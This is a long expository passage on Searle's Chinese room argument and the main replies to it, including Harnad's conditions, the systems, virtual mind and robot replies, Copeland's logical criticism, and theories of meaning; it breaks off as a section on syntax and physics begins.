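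Searle changed his mind about what it is to be a computer. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he wrote that in 1980 he had wrongly taken it for granted that a machine's symbols were there in the machine. He now argued that something runs a program only relative to a person who interprets it that way. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, his book *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992) makes a similar argument. He had said in 1980 that everything is a digital computer, but now said that almost anything can be described as one and nothing is one intrinsically. By 2009 he was calling strong AI incoherent rather than false.

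Searle returned to the subject in a 2014 review of books by the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Luciano Floridi. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) reports his complaint that both books neglected the role of consciousness. He also went back to his example of a computer adding 2 and 2. He now argued that the answer has no significance until a person interprets it, according to *John R. Searle, "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) on the website COVE.

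These later claims broaden Searle's case against strong AI, but they don't rule out any more machines. An artificial brain with the right causal powers could be conscious whether or not anyone described it as a computer.

In a 2010 passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Searle explained the limits of his argument. The phrase "same implemented program" groups systems by the program they run, without specifying what they are made of or whether they have the specific powers of the brain. An operator, a silicon chip and a collection of beer cans all belong to the group if they run the same program. So if the operator doesn't understand Chinese, running the program isn't enough to understand Chinese.

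### Harnad's condition

Harnad had already made this idea central to his account of the argument in 2001. He summarised strong AI as three claims, then rewrote them as claims computationalists would actually accept.

| Strong AI, as Harnad summarised it | Harnad's version |
|---|---|
| The mind is a computer program. | Mental states are just implementations of the right program. |
| The brain is irrelevant. | Computational states are implementation-independent. |
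| The Turing test is decisive. | There is no stronger empirical test for mental states than the Turing test. |

The changes remove some easy objections. Computationalists don't think that a program stored on a disk has a mind, because the program has to be running. They also don't think a person could keep their mental states after losing their brain. Something physical has to run the program, but its physical details make no difference to which computational state it is in. The Turing test only has to be the best evidence available, not infallible.

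Searle's argument depends on implementation-independence, the assumption that whether a system understands Chinese depends on the program it runs and not on what runs it. If this holds, and C is a program for understanding Chinese, then either every system running C understands Chinese or none does. One operator who runs C without understanding Chinese is therefore enough to show that no system running C understands it, whatever kind of machine it is.

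If understanding also depends on what the system running C is made of, the operator's failure to understand doesn't show that a laptop running C would fail too. But strong AI would still be false, because running C would not be sufficient for understanding.

Harnad calls this method "Searle's Periscope". People normally can't check whether another being has a mind, because they can't become that being. But if a mental state is nothing more than a computational state, a person can get into the same computational state and find out whether the mental state comes with it. In the Chinese room, the operator does this and finds no understanding of Chinese. (Critics who make the systems reply would say that the operator is looking in the wrong place.)

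A defender of computers might answer that a silicon chip is the right kind of thing to run the program and the operator is not. Harnad replies that this gives up implementation-independence, and computationalism with it. He is right, but someone willing to give up both can still believe that a laptop understands Chinese, and the Chinese room does not refute that belief.

### Sensors and other parts that do not compute

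Harnad's condition also matters for machines that do more than compute. A camera, for example, turns light into electrical signals. An operator following rules could process the numbers from a camera, but could not turn light into signals.

Searle discussed a robot with a television camera, arms and legs connected to a computer. He imagined the operator doing the computer's job, receiving symbols from the camera and sending others to the motors without knowing where they came from or went. He concluded that neither the operator nor the robot had the relevant mental states. He pointed out that anyone who thinks the robot's body makes a difference has conceded that cognition involves more than symbol manipulation.

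That concession is enough to defeat strong AI, but it doesn't show that the robot lacks understanding. The operator has replaced only the computer, not the camera and motors. Harnad argues that the periscope fails in such cases because the operator can't be the whole system. On his account, the room shows that the robot's program is not enough for understanding. Searle needed another reason to conclude that the whole robot understands nothing.

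Harnad explains the difference by imagining engineers copying a duck. One copy might only quack like a duck, another might also walk and swim like one, and a third might also be the same inside. The usual Turing test, done in writing, is like testing only the quack. A robotic version would test whether the machine could also see, move and handle objects as a person does. Harnad thinks Searle's argument applies only to a purely computational machine taking the written test.

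Harnad thinks Searle went too far in treating the Chinese room as a general refutation of the Turing test and as a reason for researchers to turn from computation to the brain. He replies that researchers could also build machines that combine computation with other processes, or that do not compute at all, without copying a brain. He favours connecting a machine's symbols to the world through sensors and neural networks.

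According to Harnad, the argument applies to a system when someone says that it has a mental state purely because of its computational state. Real computers have keyboards and screens, which don't compute, but this doesn't exempt them from the argument. Nobody claimed that SAM understood stories because it had a keyboard. A camera matters only if it is supposed to be part of what produces the understanding, and anyone who says so has to explain how it helps.

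## Does the operator's failure to understand show that nothing understands?

Most critics of the Chinese room agree with Searle that the operator doesn't understand Chinese, but they object to his conclusion that nothing else in the room understands it either. The answers come from an operator, a rulebook, a stock of symbols and a lot of scratch paper working together, and Searle considered only whether the operator understands.

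### The systems reply

Searle called this objection the systems reply. In his 1980 version, the operator is one part of a system, and the system as a whole understands the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the philosophers Ned Block, Daniel Dennett and Jerry Fodor among its many supporters. Another supporter, Georges Rey, compared the operator to a computer's central processing unit, the chip that carries out instructions.

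In "The Mind as the Software of the Brain", which Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply* quotes at length, Block separated the modest claim that Searle's argument has a gap from the bold claim that the system understands Chinese. If the operator doesn't understand Chinese, it doesn't follow that the system doesn't, just as Bill's company may have sold uranium to North Korea even if Bill never has. Block expected that the CPUs of future thinking computers would not think either, but would be parts of things that do.

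The claim that something other than the operator understands Chinese is less strange than it sounds, because the operator contributes so little to the answers. If a second operator takes over halfway through a conversation and both follow the rules correctly, nobody outside will notice. But if someone swaps the rulebook for one based on a person with different opinions and a different favourite colour, the answers will change at once. If anything in the room understands Chinese, it would be odd if it were the operator, since anyone who can follow the rules could take the operator's place.

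The reply also affects the narrow argument, whose first premise is that if strong AI is true, anything running the program C understands Chinese. An operator without the rules, symbols or paper isn't running C. If the whole room runs C, an operator who understands no Chinese isn't an exception to the premise.

### Copeland's logical criticism

In *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, the philosopher Jack Copeland argues that Searle starts with a premise about the person in the room and ends with a conclusion about the system, with nothing to connect the two. This objection doesn't require the system to understand anything, and Copeland himself thinks that Schank's program SAM did not understand its stories.

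Copeland returned to the point in "The Chinese Room from a Logical Point of View" (2002), where he called the operator Clerk. He wrote that nobody would conclude, just because Clerk has no taxable assets in Japan, that the organisation Clerk works for has none. He calls his criticism the logical reply and distinguishes it from the systems reply, which he thinks begs the question by assuming that the system understands.

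The computer scientist Robert Damper, in *The Chinese Room Argument: Dead but Not Yet Buried*, objected that a company can own assets because the law created it to stand in for a person, which is not true of a room. This misses Copeland's point, which is about the form of the argument. One example with a true premise and a false conclusion is enough to show that the form is invalid, however little companies resemble rooms. Damper's other objection is better. Many people who make the systems reply could be content to say that the system *might* understand, which would leave little difference between their reply and Copeland's.

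### Memorising the rulebook

Searle answered the systems reply by imagining that the operator memorises the rules and the symbols, does all the calculations mentally, and works outdoors without the room. The system then contains nothing that isn't in the operator, who still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that the system can't understand Chinese either, "because the system is just a part of him."

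Searle was a little embarrassed to give even this answer, because he found the systems reply so implausible. He could not see how combining a person who didn't understand Chinese with bits of paper could make something that did.

Searle's move of having the operator memorise the rulebook gets some support from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued in 1998 that a mind can extend into the world. Their example was Otto, who has lost much of his memory and relies on a notebook instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Searle's operator does the reverse of Otto. If moving information out of the head into a notebook can preserve an ability, then moving the rulebook into the head should give the operator any ability that the room had. The comparison isn't exact, though, since Otto can read his notebook, while the memorised Chinese symbols mean nothing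 to the operator.

Block replied that memorising the other parts of the system makes them harder to see but doesn't remove them. The operator used to copy symbols from one piece of scratch paper to another, and now copies them between imagined pieces of paper. The operator is doing the CPU's job and simulating the rest of the machine. So if the room understood Chinese before, there is still a system that understands it, now inside the operator's head.

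### Can a part understand what the whole person doesn't?

Copeland noticed that the memorised version is valid only if Searle adds a principle he never defended, that if a person can't do something, no part of that person can. Copeland calls this the part-of principle.

The principle that no part of a person can do what the whole person can't is false as a general rule. A person can't fit inside a matchbox, for example, but one of their teeth can. Searle needs the principle to hold for mental abilities, so Copeland offered a counterexample involving one. He imagined AI researchers imprinting a program on a small area of a man's brain without harming his other abilities. The program proves theorems in tense logic, a branch of logic that deals with past and future. When the researchers type in formulas, proofs appear on a screen, but the man can make nothing of them. Part of him can therefore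 prove the theorems even though he can't.

Searle could insist that the man can now prove theorems because part of him can. But that would mean disregarding the man's sincere statement that he can't, and Searle's own argument relies on the operator's sincere denial of understanding Chinese. Searle could also try to restrict the principle to understanding, because only whole people understand things. Copeland points out that this conflicts with Searle's own remark that he saw nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English.

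Copeland's 2002 paper gives another example. Parts of the brain solve the equations that let people catch cricket balls, but most cricketers couldn't solve those equations themselves.

These examples are not quite as strong as Copeland needs to show that the part-of principle fails for understanding. Searle could say that the patch of brain produces correct proofs without understanding logic, just as the operator produces correct Chinese without understanding it, and that the cricketer's brain behaves as if it were solving equations. The examples show that part of a person can perform an intellectual task that the person can't, but not that a part can *understand* something that the person doesn't. But Searle claimed to have refuted strong AI, so he needed a reason to think that a part can't do this, and he gave none that doesn't already assume that strong AI is false.

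### The virtual mind reply

Some of Searle's critics answered that the running program would create a second mind, and that this mind would be what understands Chinese if anything inside the memorising operator does. The AI researchers Marvin Minsky, Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher suggested this in 1980, and Maudlin took it up in 1989. Philosophers call it the virtual mind reply. The systems reply is that the whole system understands Chinese, whereas the virtual mind reply is that a new subject does. This subject exists because the system is running, as a character in a video game exists because a console is running. The character is distinct from the console, which can run several characters at once.

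The philosopher David Cole thinks the reply becomes more convincing when the conversation is about something other than hamburgers. Suppose the people outside ask, in Chinese, "How tall are you?", "Where do you live?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't give the operator's height, address or breakfast, because the operator's memories and opinions play no part in producing them. So if the answers express anyone's understanding, it isn't the operator's.

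Cole then imagined a single program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. Suppose, for example, that the Chinese answers describe a nurse who grew up in Harbin and dislikes spicy food, while the Korean answers describe a retired fisherman from Busan who eats mostly spicy food. When asked, each firmly denies speaking the other's language, even though one operator produces both sets of answers by following one set of rules.

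Cole supposes that both sets of answers come from real understanding. Whoever understands the Chinese questions knows no Korean, so a different mind must understand the Korean ones. Neither mind can be the operator, who knows neither language. Nor can both be the system, because two different things can't both be identical to a third. Cole concludes that minds are more abstract than the physical systems that produce them.

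Cole's argument is good, but it depends on the assumption that the answers come from real understanding. A novelist can write letters from a nurse in Harbin and a fisherman in Busan, each with their own memories, without bringing two more people into existence. Cole's example shows who would understand Chinese if running the program created understanding, but not that running it would create any. The example is still a problem for Searle, because his evidence was that the operator doesn't understand, and if Cole is right, strong AI never implied that the operator would.

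Block made the separation between the operator and the second mind more vivid by imagining the work as a nine-to-five job. An employee who has memorised the program follows it during working hours. If a colleague says something in English, the employee responds as the program specifies, perhaps by asking in Chinese that the colleague speak Chinese. At five the employee stops following the program and is again an English speaker who doesn't understand Chinese. Block thinks that two intelligent systems share one body, and that neither is aware of the other's thoughts. He compares them to the personalities of someone with multiple personalities, where one often doesn't know about another.

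### The case against a hidden mind

Searle had already considered the suggestion that the memorising operator contains two subsystems, one for English and one for Chinese. He replied that the two aren't even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". But that describes what the *operator* knows about the Chinese symbols. Someone who asked the Chinese system what a hamburger is would get an excellent answer in Chinese. Searle would deny that the answer shows any understanding, and his opponents would reply that his description of the Chinese subsystem assumes what he was supposed to prove.

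Searle likewise accused defenders of the systems reply of begging the question by simply insisting that the system must understand. The only reason he could see to believe in a subsystem that understands Chinese was that the operator had the right program and could pass the Turing test. But the dispute was over whether these are enough for understanding.

This is a fair criticism of the bold claim that the room definitely understands Chinese. Anyone who makes that claim needs a reason, and the room's good answers aren't a sufficient reason if the other side has already denied that good answers are enough. The criticism doesn't apply to the modest claim, which is only that Searle hasn't ruled out the possibility that the room understands.

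Searle also thought the systems reply implied that absurd things have minds. If a program with suitable inputs and outputs is enough for a subsystem to understand, he argued, then his stomach understands too, since people can also describe it as running programs, and so do his heart and liver. He quoted the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs, and replied that a theory of mind has to explain the difference between minds and thermostats.

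A supporter of strong AI can answer that not just any program will do, and that stomachs show no ability to converse. Searle anticipated this and said that the Chinese symbols carry information only for the people who interpret them, and that those people could interpret the contents of his stomach too if they liked. If he is right, no physical fact settles which program a thing is running, which is a much deeper problem for strong AI than the one the stomach example raises. But the stomach example doesn't establish this. By itself, it is a good objection only to people who attribute beliefs as freely as McCarthy did.

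Harnad objected to the second mind for a different reason. In *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992), the computer scientist Donald Perlis defended it, complaining that Searle offered no argument against a mind at a higher level, which is exactly what computationalists say a program produces. Harnad answered that Searle's argument was never meant to be a proof, and that nobody can prove a stone doesn't understand Chinese either. In his view, Searle showed that a theory that had seemed plausible has an implausible consequence, which is a reason to give up the theory.

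Harnad thought it implausible that memorising symbols could give a person a second mind. He pointed out that multiple personalities normally have causes such as early abuse, and that nobody has acquired one by memorising symbols. He asked whether a person who does sums by rote, without understanding the mathematics, has a virtual mind inside them that does understand it. He later wrote that this sort of speculation could save even creationism.

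Perlis and Harnad also disagreed about chess. Perlis imagined someone who, like the operator of Turing's paper machine, follows rules that amount to chess without knowing that there is a game. He thought chess was obviously being played, although not by that person. Harnad said no chess was being played, because chess needs a player and there was none. Further facts about the case would probably not change either man's mind.

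According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose imagined a Chinese room the size of India, with the people of India doing the processing. He found it very implausible that people carrying out a program could produce a disembodied understanding that made no difference to their own consciousness.

Cole had already imagined a case in which each of his own neurons was conscious and knew what it was doing, such as receiving chemicals from its neighbours and releasing some of its own. The neurons would find it very implausible that their combined activity produced somebody who understood English, but they would be wrong. So if a second mind seems incredible to those doing the work, that is poor evidence that it doesn't exist. It isn't evidence that it does exist, either, and Harnad can still say that people know brains produce minds and don't know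 that programs do.

### Shaffer's possible world

Michael Shaffer thinks that the usual systems replies beg the question, but that a weaker one succeeds. In *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room* (2009), he set out Searle's argument in numbered steps and found that it needs the premise that if the operator lacks the mental states of a native Chinese speaker, then syntax isn't sufficient for mental content. Searle treated the connection between syntax and semantics as a matter of logic, so Shaffer argued that the premise has to hold in every possible world (every way things could have been).

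Shaffer then described a world in which it fails. This world is like ours, except perhaps that it has a law of nature by which meaning emerges from sufficiently rich systems of syntax, much as liquidity emerges from large numbers of molecules. The operator could still fail to understand Chinese, because the rules might not be rich enough, but a richer system would understand. Shaffer saw no contradiction in this description and noted that the world might even be our own.

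This shows again that an operator's ignorance doesn't settle what other systems can do, but it is less clear that it rescues strong AI as Searle defined it. In Shaffer's world, meaning comes from syntax and a special law of nature. Searle denied that syntax was sufficient *by itself*, and without that law the same syntax would produce no meaning. Supporters of strong AI who rely on Shaffer therefore give up the view that having the right program is all there is to having a mind. They can keep the more cautious view that in our world, as a matter of natural fact, some programs produce understanding when they run.

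### Kaernbach's experiment

In 2005 the psychologist Christian Kaernbach reported an experimental test of the virtual mind reply. His participants learned the rules of a finite field, a system of arithmetic with a limited set of numbers. One example uses the numbers 0 to 4 and starts again from 0 after 4, so that 3 plus 4 makes 2. Kaernbach replaced the numbers with letters. The participants first looked up the answers in a table and eventually knew the rules by heart, as Searle's memorising operator does.

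They became good at the task, but those who hadn't been told what the letters stood for reported no knowledge of their meaning. To test whether they had this knowledge without realising it, Kaernbach compared their reaction times with those of a control group who knew about the arithmetic. If the uninformed participants had been unconsciously treating the letters as numbers, they should have been fast and slow on the same problems as the control group.

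The two patterns matched quite closely, but Kaernbach found no trace of hidden understanding. He could explain the match by how much the participants had to hold in memory and by how one response prepares a person for the next, neither of which has anything to do with what the letters mean.

Kaernbach's result supports Searle's claim that people can master rules for symbols without learning what the symbols mean, which his critics had mostly conceded already. It is much weaker evidence about virtual minds, for two reasons. First, a small table of sums is far simpler than a program that can hold a conversation in Chinese, and nobody had predicted that the table would create a second person. Second, the experiment measured the participants' reaction times, which could reveal what the participants tacitly knew, but a separate mind of the kind Cole and Block describe might not affect those times.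 Even if Kaernbach had found signs of understanding, the simplest explanation would have been that some participants had partly worked out the arithmetic.

### Intuition and speed

An experiment can't easily settle the matter, so both sides rely on what seems plausible. Block objected in 1980 that Searle's argument relies on intuitions that certain things don't think. He argued that people should sometimes overrule their intuitions, and that they might have to adjust the concept of understanding if some computers turned out to be like humans in the respects that matter. Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a story that leads people to a conclusion by making it feel obvious. The psychologist Steven Pinker cited a science fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans think, because human heads are full of meat.

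Searle relies on two intuitions, however, and the systems reply challenges only the second, which is more doubtful. The first is that the operator in the room wouldn't understand Chinese. Readers have good reason to believe this, because they know from experience what it is like to follow instructions without grasping the point of them. The second is that nothing else in the room understands Chinese either. Readers have much less reason to trust this intuition, because they have no experience with a system that holds perfect conversations by using a rulebook.

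Damper went further about the version in which the operator memorises the whole program, arguing that this is so far beyond any human being that nobody, including Searle, knows what it would be like. He remembered learning his multiplication tables by rote as a child. The more he used them to solve problems, the more he felt that he understood multiplication, and he couldn't say when the change took place. Damper admitted that the cases differ, because a teacher was helping him to see the point, while the operator doesn't know that the symbols are questions. Still, his experience makes Searle's confidence about the memorising operator look a little hasty.

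Speed is another possible source of error. Turing was slow when he ran his chess program by hand, and a person running a program for Chinese would be far slower. Dennett argued that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't keep up with its surroundings isn't intelligent in practice, however complex it is. On this view, a fast computer could be intelligent even though the room isn't. Pinker thought that the slowness misleads people, as it does in the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland's example of a person who waves a magnet in the dark and sees no light.

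Maudlin disagreed with Dennett, although he also opposed Searle's argument. He thought that extreme slowness didn't violate any necessary condition for thought or consciousness. This seems right about understanding. If aliens processed information a thousand times faster than people do, that would not show that people fail to understand their own languages. The room's slowness may explain why readers find it hard to imagine that the room understands Chinese, but a computer's speed doesn't give it an ability that the room lacks. Harnad also rejected the appeal to speed. He regarded the idea that computation turns into thought at a certain speed as a guess that people had made up to save computationalism.

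### What philosophers think

Harnad wrote in 2001 that the overwhelming majority of people in the debate thought Searle's argument was wrong, including many who agreed that computers can't understand. In October and November 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, invited 7,685 philosophers to a survey, and 1,785 completed it. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021), 67% said that the Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, and 18% said that it does. This doesn't necessarily contradict Harnad, because someone can agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese and still think Searle's argument is wrong.

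These figures measure something different from what Harnad was talking about. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the two options as "doesn't understand or understands", without asking whether Searle's argument is any good. Copeland could choose "doesn't understand" if he pictured a program like SAM, and still think the argument invalid. The wording also doesn't specify whether the question is about the operator or the system, which is the distinction the systems reply relies on. The organisers put the Chinese room question to about a sixth of the participants and let the others choose whether to answer it, so people with a particular interest in the subject may be overrepresented.

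Controlled studies of how people outside philosophy judge the Chinese room are hard to find. Much of the experimental research on lay views of the mind asks whether ordinary people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience. According to *What does CXPhi research tell us about the folk view on consciousness?* (2022), the leading interpretation is that they don't. Early studies that suggested that they do either failed to replicate or had problems with their methods. If that interpretation is correct, people who say that the room doesn't understand Chinese may not be making a judgement about consciousness.

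### What remains of the narrow argument

Suppose that the systems reply succeeds, at least in its modest form. Searle's premise about the operator is still true, and it still supports a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, running the program C produces an understanding of Chinese in something.
2. The operator could run C, even from memory, without coming to understand Chinese.
3. So if strong AI is true, the understanding that C produces need not belong to whoever carries out its steps.

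The operator's failure to understand rules out the version of strong AI on which anything that carries out the right program comes to understand Chinese by doing so. A supporter of strong AI therefore can't say that a laptop's processor understands Chinese merely because it executes the right instructions. They have to say that the understanding belongs to the whole machine, or to a mind that the running program creates.

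To conclude from this that strong AI is false, Searle also needs the premise that nothing other than the operator understands Chinese when C is running. The Chinese room doesn't establish that premise, because the operator can report only on the operator's own understanding. The premise is false if the bold form of the systems reply is correct. If only the modest form is correct, the premise may be true, but Searle has to support it another way, most obviously with his claim that a program is nothing but syntax.

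## Is a running program nothing but syntax?

Searle's broad argument is that programs are only syntax, that minds have semantics, and that syntax isn't enough for semantics. If it succeeds, it closes the gap in the narrow argument, because adding rules and paper to an operator who knows no Chinese would only add syntax. Much of its appeal comes from formal logic, where symbols do mean nothing until somebody gives them a meaning.

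### Symbols without meanings

A logician who builds a formal system starts with symbols and rules for turning strings of them into new strings. Suppose a system contains a star and three rules. Given two strings X and Y, you may write X★Y. Given X★Y, you may write X, and you may also write Y. Someone could apply these rules without considering what the star means.

If the star means "and", the rules never lead from true statements to a false one. From "Lima is in Peru and snow is white", they let you write "Lima is in Peru". If the star means "or", the rules can lead from a true statement to a false one. From "Lima is in Spain or snow is white", which is true, they let you write "Lima is in Spain". The marks and the rules are the same in both cases. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the logician has to supply a semantics separately and then prove that the rules preserve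 truth. Searle thought the symbols in a computer also had to be given their meaning separately.

Logic also encouraged his opponents. Within known limits, logicians can write rules that mirror relations of meaning, so that whenever one statement follows from others, a series of purely syntactic steps leads to it. Searle describes how this led people to hope that if they got the syntax right, the semantics would follow. But the mirroring explains only how a machine can get from truths to other truths, not how "Lima" came to be about a city.

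A written sentence about Lima has what philosophers call **derived intentionality**, because it is about Lima only through people's use of it. A thought about Lima has **original intentionality** if it is about Lima without anyone having to interpret it. Searle held that a computer's states have only derived intentionality, like the sentences in a book.

Dennett rejects the distinction because he thinks all intentionality is derived, even in people. On his view, when we say that a woman believes it will rain, we are using a method of predicting what she will do, and the same method works on some machines. Other critics think a thing can be about something whether or not anyone interprets it. A photograph of Turing is of Turing even if everybody who sees it takes him for someone else. A computer's states might be about things in this way too, but that would give strong AI only modest support,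 since a photograph doesn't understand anything.

### The recipe and the cake

Unlike the symbols in a logic textbook, a running computer does things. Dennett pointed out that a program lying on a shelf can't even add. In the machine, changes in voltage cause other changes in voltage, and people find it useful to describe some of the voltages as 0s and 1s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a toaster. If a light square counts as 0 and a dark square as 1, a toaster rewrites 0s as 1s, but nobody finds it puzzling that this syntactic operation also produces toast.

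The word "formal" makes the difference easy to miss. Kuczynski (2006), in *Two Concepts of "Form" and the So-Called Computational Theory of Mind*, argues that the word can refer either to syntax or to physical shape. A key's physical shape, unlike its place in a notation, can open a door.

The philosophers Margaret Boden and John Haugeland both saw some meaning in a running program. Boden thought that a program's effects on a machine gave it "a toehold in semantics". An instruction to turn a pixel red, for example, is connected to the pixel, which is outside the program. Haugeland argued that people can make sense of a processor as executing a program only if it responds to the instructions as meaningful. Even if both are right, this is very little meaning, since a processor that in some sense understands "copy this number" may have nothing that connects the number with hamburgers.

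Chalmers turned the objection into a parody in a post to an internet discussion group, *Re: No more Chinese rooms, please?* (1990). He used a version of Searle's argument that ends with a conclusion about running a program:

| Searle's argument | Chalmers's parody |
|---|---|
| Programs are syntactic. | Recipes are syntactic. |
| Minds have semantics. | Cakes are crumbly. |
| Syntax is not sufficient for semantics. | Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness. |
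| So implementing the right program is not sufficient for a mind. | So implementing the right recipe is not sufficient for a cake. |

A recipe is a string of words and numbers, so the first line of the parody is true. Some cakes are crumbly, and no arrangement of words on a page is, so the next two lines are also true. But the conclusion is false, because people who follow a good recipe get a cake. The premises are about a recipe on paper, and the conclusion is about carrying it out, so the premises show only that the recipe itself isn't a cake. In the same way, Searle's premises show that a program stored on a disk isn't a mind, which computationalists already believed. Chalmers compared the cook to the compiler or interpreter, the software that turns a written program into something a machine can run.

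A defender of Searle can answer that a recipe, unlike a program, calls for particular ingredients, such as flour and butter, and the cake is crumbly largely because of what they do in an oven. A program is more like a recipe that tells the cook to put the first thing on top of the second and wait, which someone could follow with gravel. Searle argued that symbols by themselves can only bring about the program's next step. A particular machine may have other powers, but they don't come from the program, because the same program could run on a machine without them.

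That answer explains why the parody's conclusion is obviously false, but it doesn't justify the inference. Anything that runs a given program must have parts that affect one another in a certain pattern, and some properties depend more on a pattern than on a material. A combination lock opens only for the right numbers because of how its parts fit together, whether it's brass or steel. A cake depends more on what it's made of, and Searle needs a reason to think that understanding does too.

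Searle could repair the argument by adding a premise that the causal pattern shared by every running copy of a program is not sufficient for semantics. This may well be true, but it isn't true by definition, as he sometimes said his original premise was. He would have to support it with the Chinese room, and his critics could then repeat the systems reply. Dennett holds the opposite view, that programming is just what could give something a mind, although he doubts that the right programs could in fact run on anything except organic brains.

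### Meaning from other symbols

If programming could give a machine's symbols meaning, there should be an explanation of how. Suppose one of the symbols in the room is the Chinese word for "hamburger". People outside know what it means, but what would make it mean hamburger to the system?

According to **conceptual role** theories, a symbol gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols in the same system. In a program like Schank's, the hamburger symbol would have links to the symbols for beef, bun, ordering and eating. Adding the symbol for "burnt" would lead to the symbol for an angry customer. The lobster symbol would share many of these links, but not the one to buns. On this view, the two symbols differ in meaning because their patterns of links differ. A supporter can also point to the star in the logic example. Its rules work if it means "and" and fail if it means "or", so the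 rules seem to help fix its meaning.

The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport calls his version "syntactic semantics" and defends it in *Computers Are Syntax All the Way Down* (2018). Semantics usually relates symbols to something else, but a system with its own internal symbols for concepts can link the Chinese word to one of those. Both ends of the link are then inside the system, so a program can handle it by syntax alone. Rapaport denies the third premise of the broad argument because he thinks understanding is a special kind of syntactic structure.

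Harnad's **symbol grounding problem** is the main difficulty for this account. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. The learner would go from symbol to symbol without ever reaching anything else. To escape, the learner would need at least some symbols to be connected to the world without going through other symbols. Harnad thought sensors and movement could provide that connection.

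A large enough network would at least rule out many wrong readings. Searle said that the operator's symbols could be read as chess moves, but that reading would probably fail if the same symbols also had to fit thousands of exchanges about recipes and the weather. Still, ruling out wrong readings doesn't connect the word to any actual hamburger. People learn about many things, such as neutrinos or Napoleon, only from descriptions, but they already know what some of the words in those descriptions refer to.

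### Meaning from causes

**Causal theories** of meaning start with that connection to the world. Roughly, a state of a system means "hamburger" if the system uses the state to represent hamburgers and hamburgers are connected to it in the right way. A state of a brain, a computer or a hydraulic machine could meet these conditions.

The difficulty is to say what the right way is. Suppose that a robot goes into a certain state when it sees a hamburger, and also when it sees a veggie burger in poor light. If the state simply meant whatever causes it, it would mean "hamburger or veggie burger in poor light", and the robot could never make a mistake. The philosophers who developed these theories dealt with this in different ways:

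- Fred Dretske appealed to history. Learning or natural selection gives a state the job of indicating hamburgers, and a state with that job can do it badly.
- Ruth Millikan also relied on history, but emphasised whatever uses the state. The state means what it had to match for its users to succeed in the past.
- Jerry Fodor proposed that veggie burgers set off the state only because hamburgers do, whereas hamburgers would set it off even if veggie burgers didn't.

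These accounts have different consequences for machines. Dretske agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, because people do the adding with them. He compared the states of most AI systems to counterfeit money, which may look perfect but has the wrong origin. But his theory seems to allow a machine to acquire the right history by learning. Fodor's condition is about what would cause what, so a machine's origin matters less.

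A theory can also combine causes with conceptual role, as Block did in 1986. The hamburger symbol would then get its meaning partly from its causal connection to hamburgers and partly from its links to the symbols for buns and eating.

Neither kind of theory requires the system to know that its symbols have meaning. Searle did not accept these theories, since he thought meaning was tied to consciousness. Dennett accused him of confusing two claims, that syntax can't produce semantics and that syntax can't produce *consciousness* of semantics. This is a fair criticism of the broad argument, which is about semantics and doesn't mention consciousness. But it would not satisfy someone who wants to know whether a machine understands, because a state can carry information about hamburgers without anything grasping it, just as tree rings carry information about past summers.

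### The robot reply

Most people know what hamburgers are because they have seen, cooked or eaten them. The robot reply is that a computer could understand its symbols if a body with cameras and arms let it learn about hamburgers in a similar way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects the reply with causal theories of reference.

Searle answered by putting the operator in place of the robot's computer. Suppose that strings of digits appear on a strip of paper in the corner of the room. When a hamburger passes in front of the robot's camera, the string 0110 appears. The operator, to whom the digits are only more symbols, looks up the rule for 0110 and sends out another string, which makes the robot's arm reach forward.

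This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the camera would help the operator understand. But causal theorists don't think a symbol's meaning has to be apparent to whoever handles it. On their view, 0110 could be about hamburgers even if the operator took it for a phone number.

Fodor replied along these lines in 1980. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he agreed with Searle that running the same program as a brain isn't enough for having beliefs. He thought a robot might have beliefs if it had the right causal connections to the world, but that a person sitting in its head didn't provide the right kind. In Fodor's view, Searle had shown at most that this odd connection fails, and had wrongly concluded that every connection would.

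Fodor's point about the inference is correct, but he admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were. That makes it hard to explain why the operator would spoil them. If the operator follows the rules reliably, hamburgers still make the arm reach forward, just as they would if a chip ran the program. In 1991 Fodor argued instead that a symbol must cause its effect directly, with nobody in between, so the operator isn't running the program. Searle called this "perhaps the most desperate" of the many criticisms he had received. He had a point, since Turing based his account of computation on clerks who carried out every step themselves.

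A causal theorist would do better to accept that an operator is moving symbols inside the robot, since that person may be no more relevant to what the robot understands than a single neuron is to what a person understands. Rey had already combined the robot and systems replies in 1986. Asked in Chinese what it could see, the robot might mention an old friend, while the operator, asked the same question by phone in English, would complain about being stuck between four walls.

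The combined reply gives a possible explanation of how a machine could have meaningful states, and Searle's version with the operator inside doesn't refute it. But the reply is not a defense of strong AI, because two robots could run the same program and differ in what their symbols were connected to. Harnad came to think that connections to the world were not enough either, and argued in 2012 that a robot with grounded symbols could still lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding.

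### The wall that runs WordStar

All these replies assume that physical facts determine which program a machine is running. Searle gave up that assumption in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, with an argument he described as different from the Chinese room. The Chinese room was meant to show that semantics isn't intrinsic to syntax, so symbols don't mean something just by being symbols. Searle now argued that syntax isn't intrinsic to physics either.

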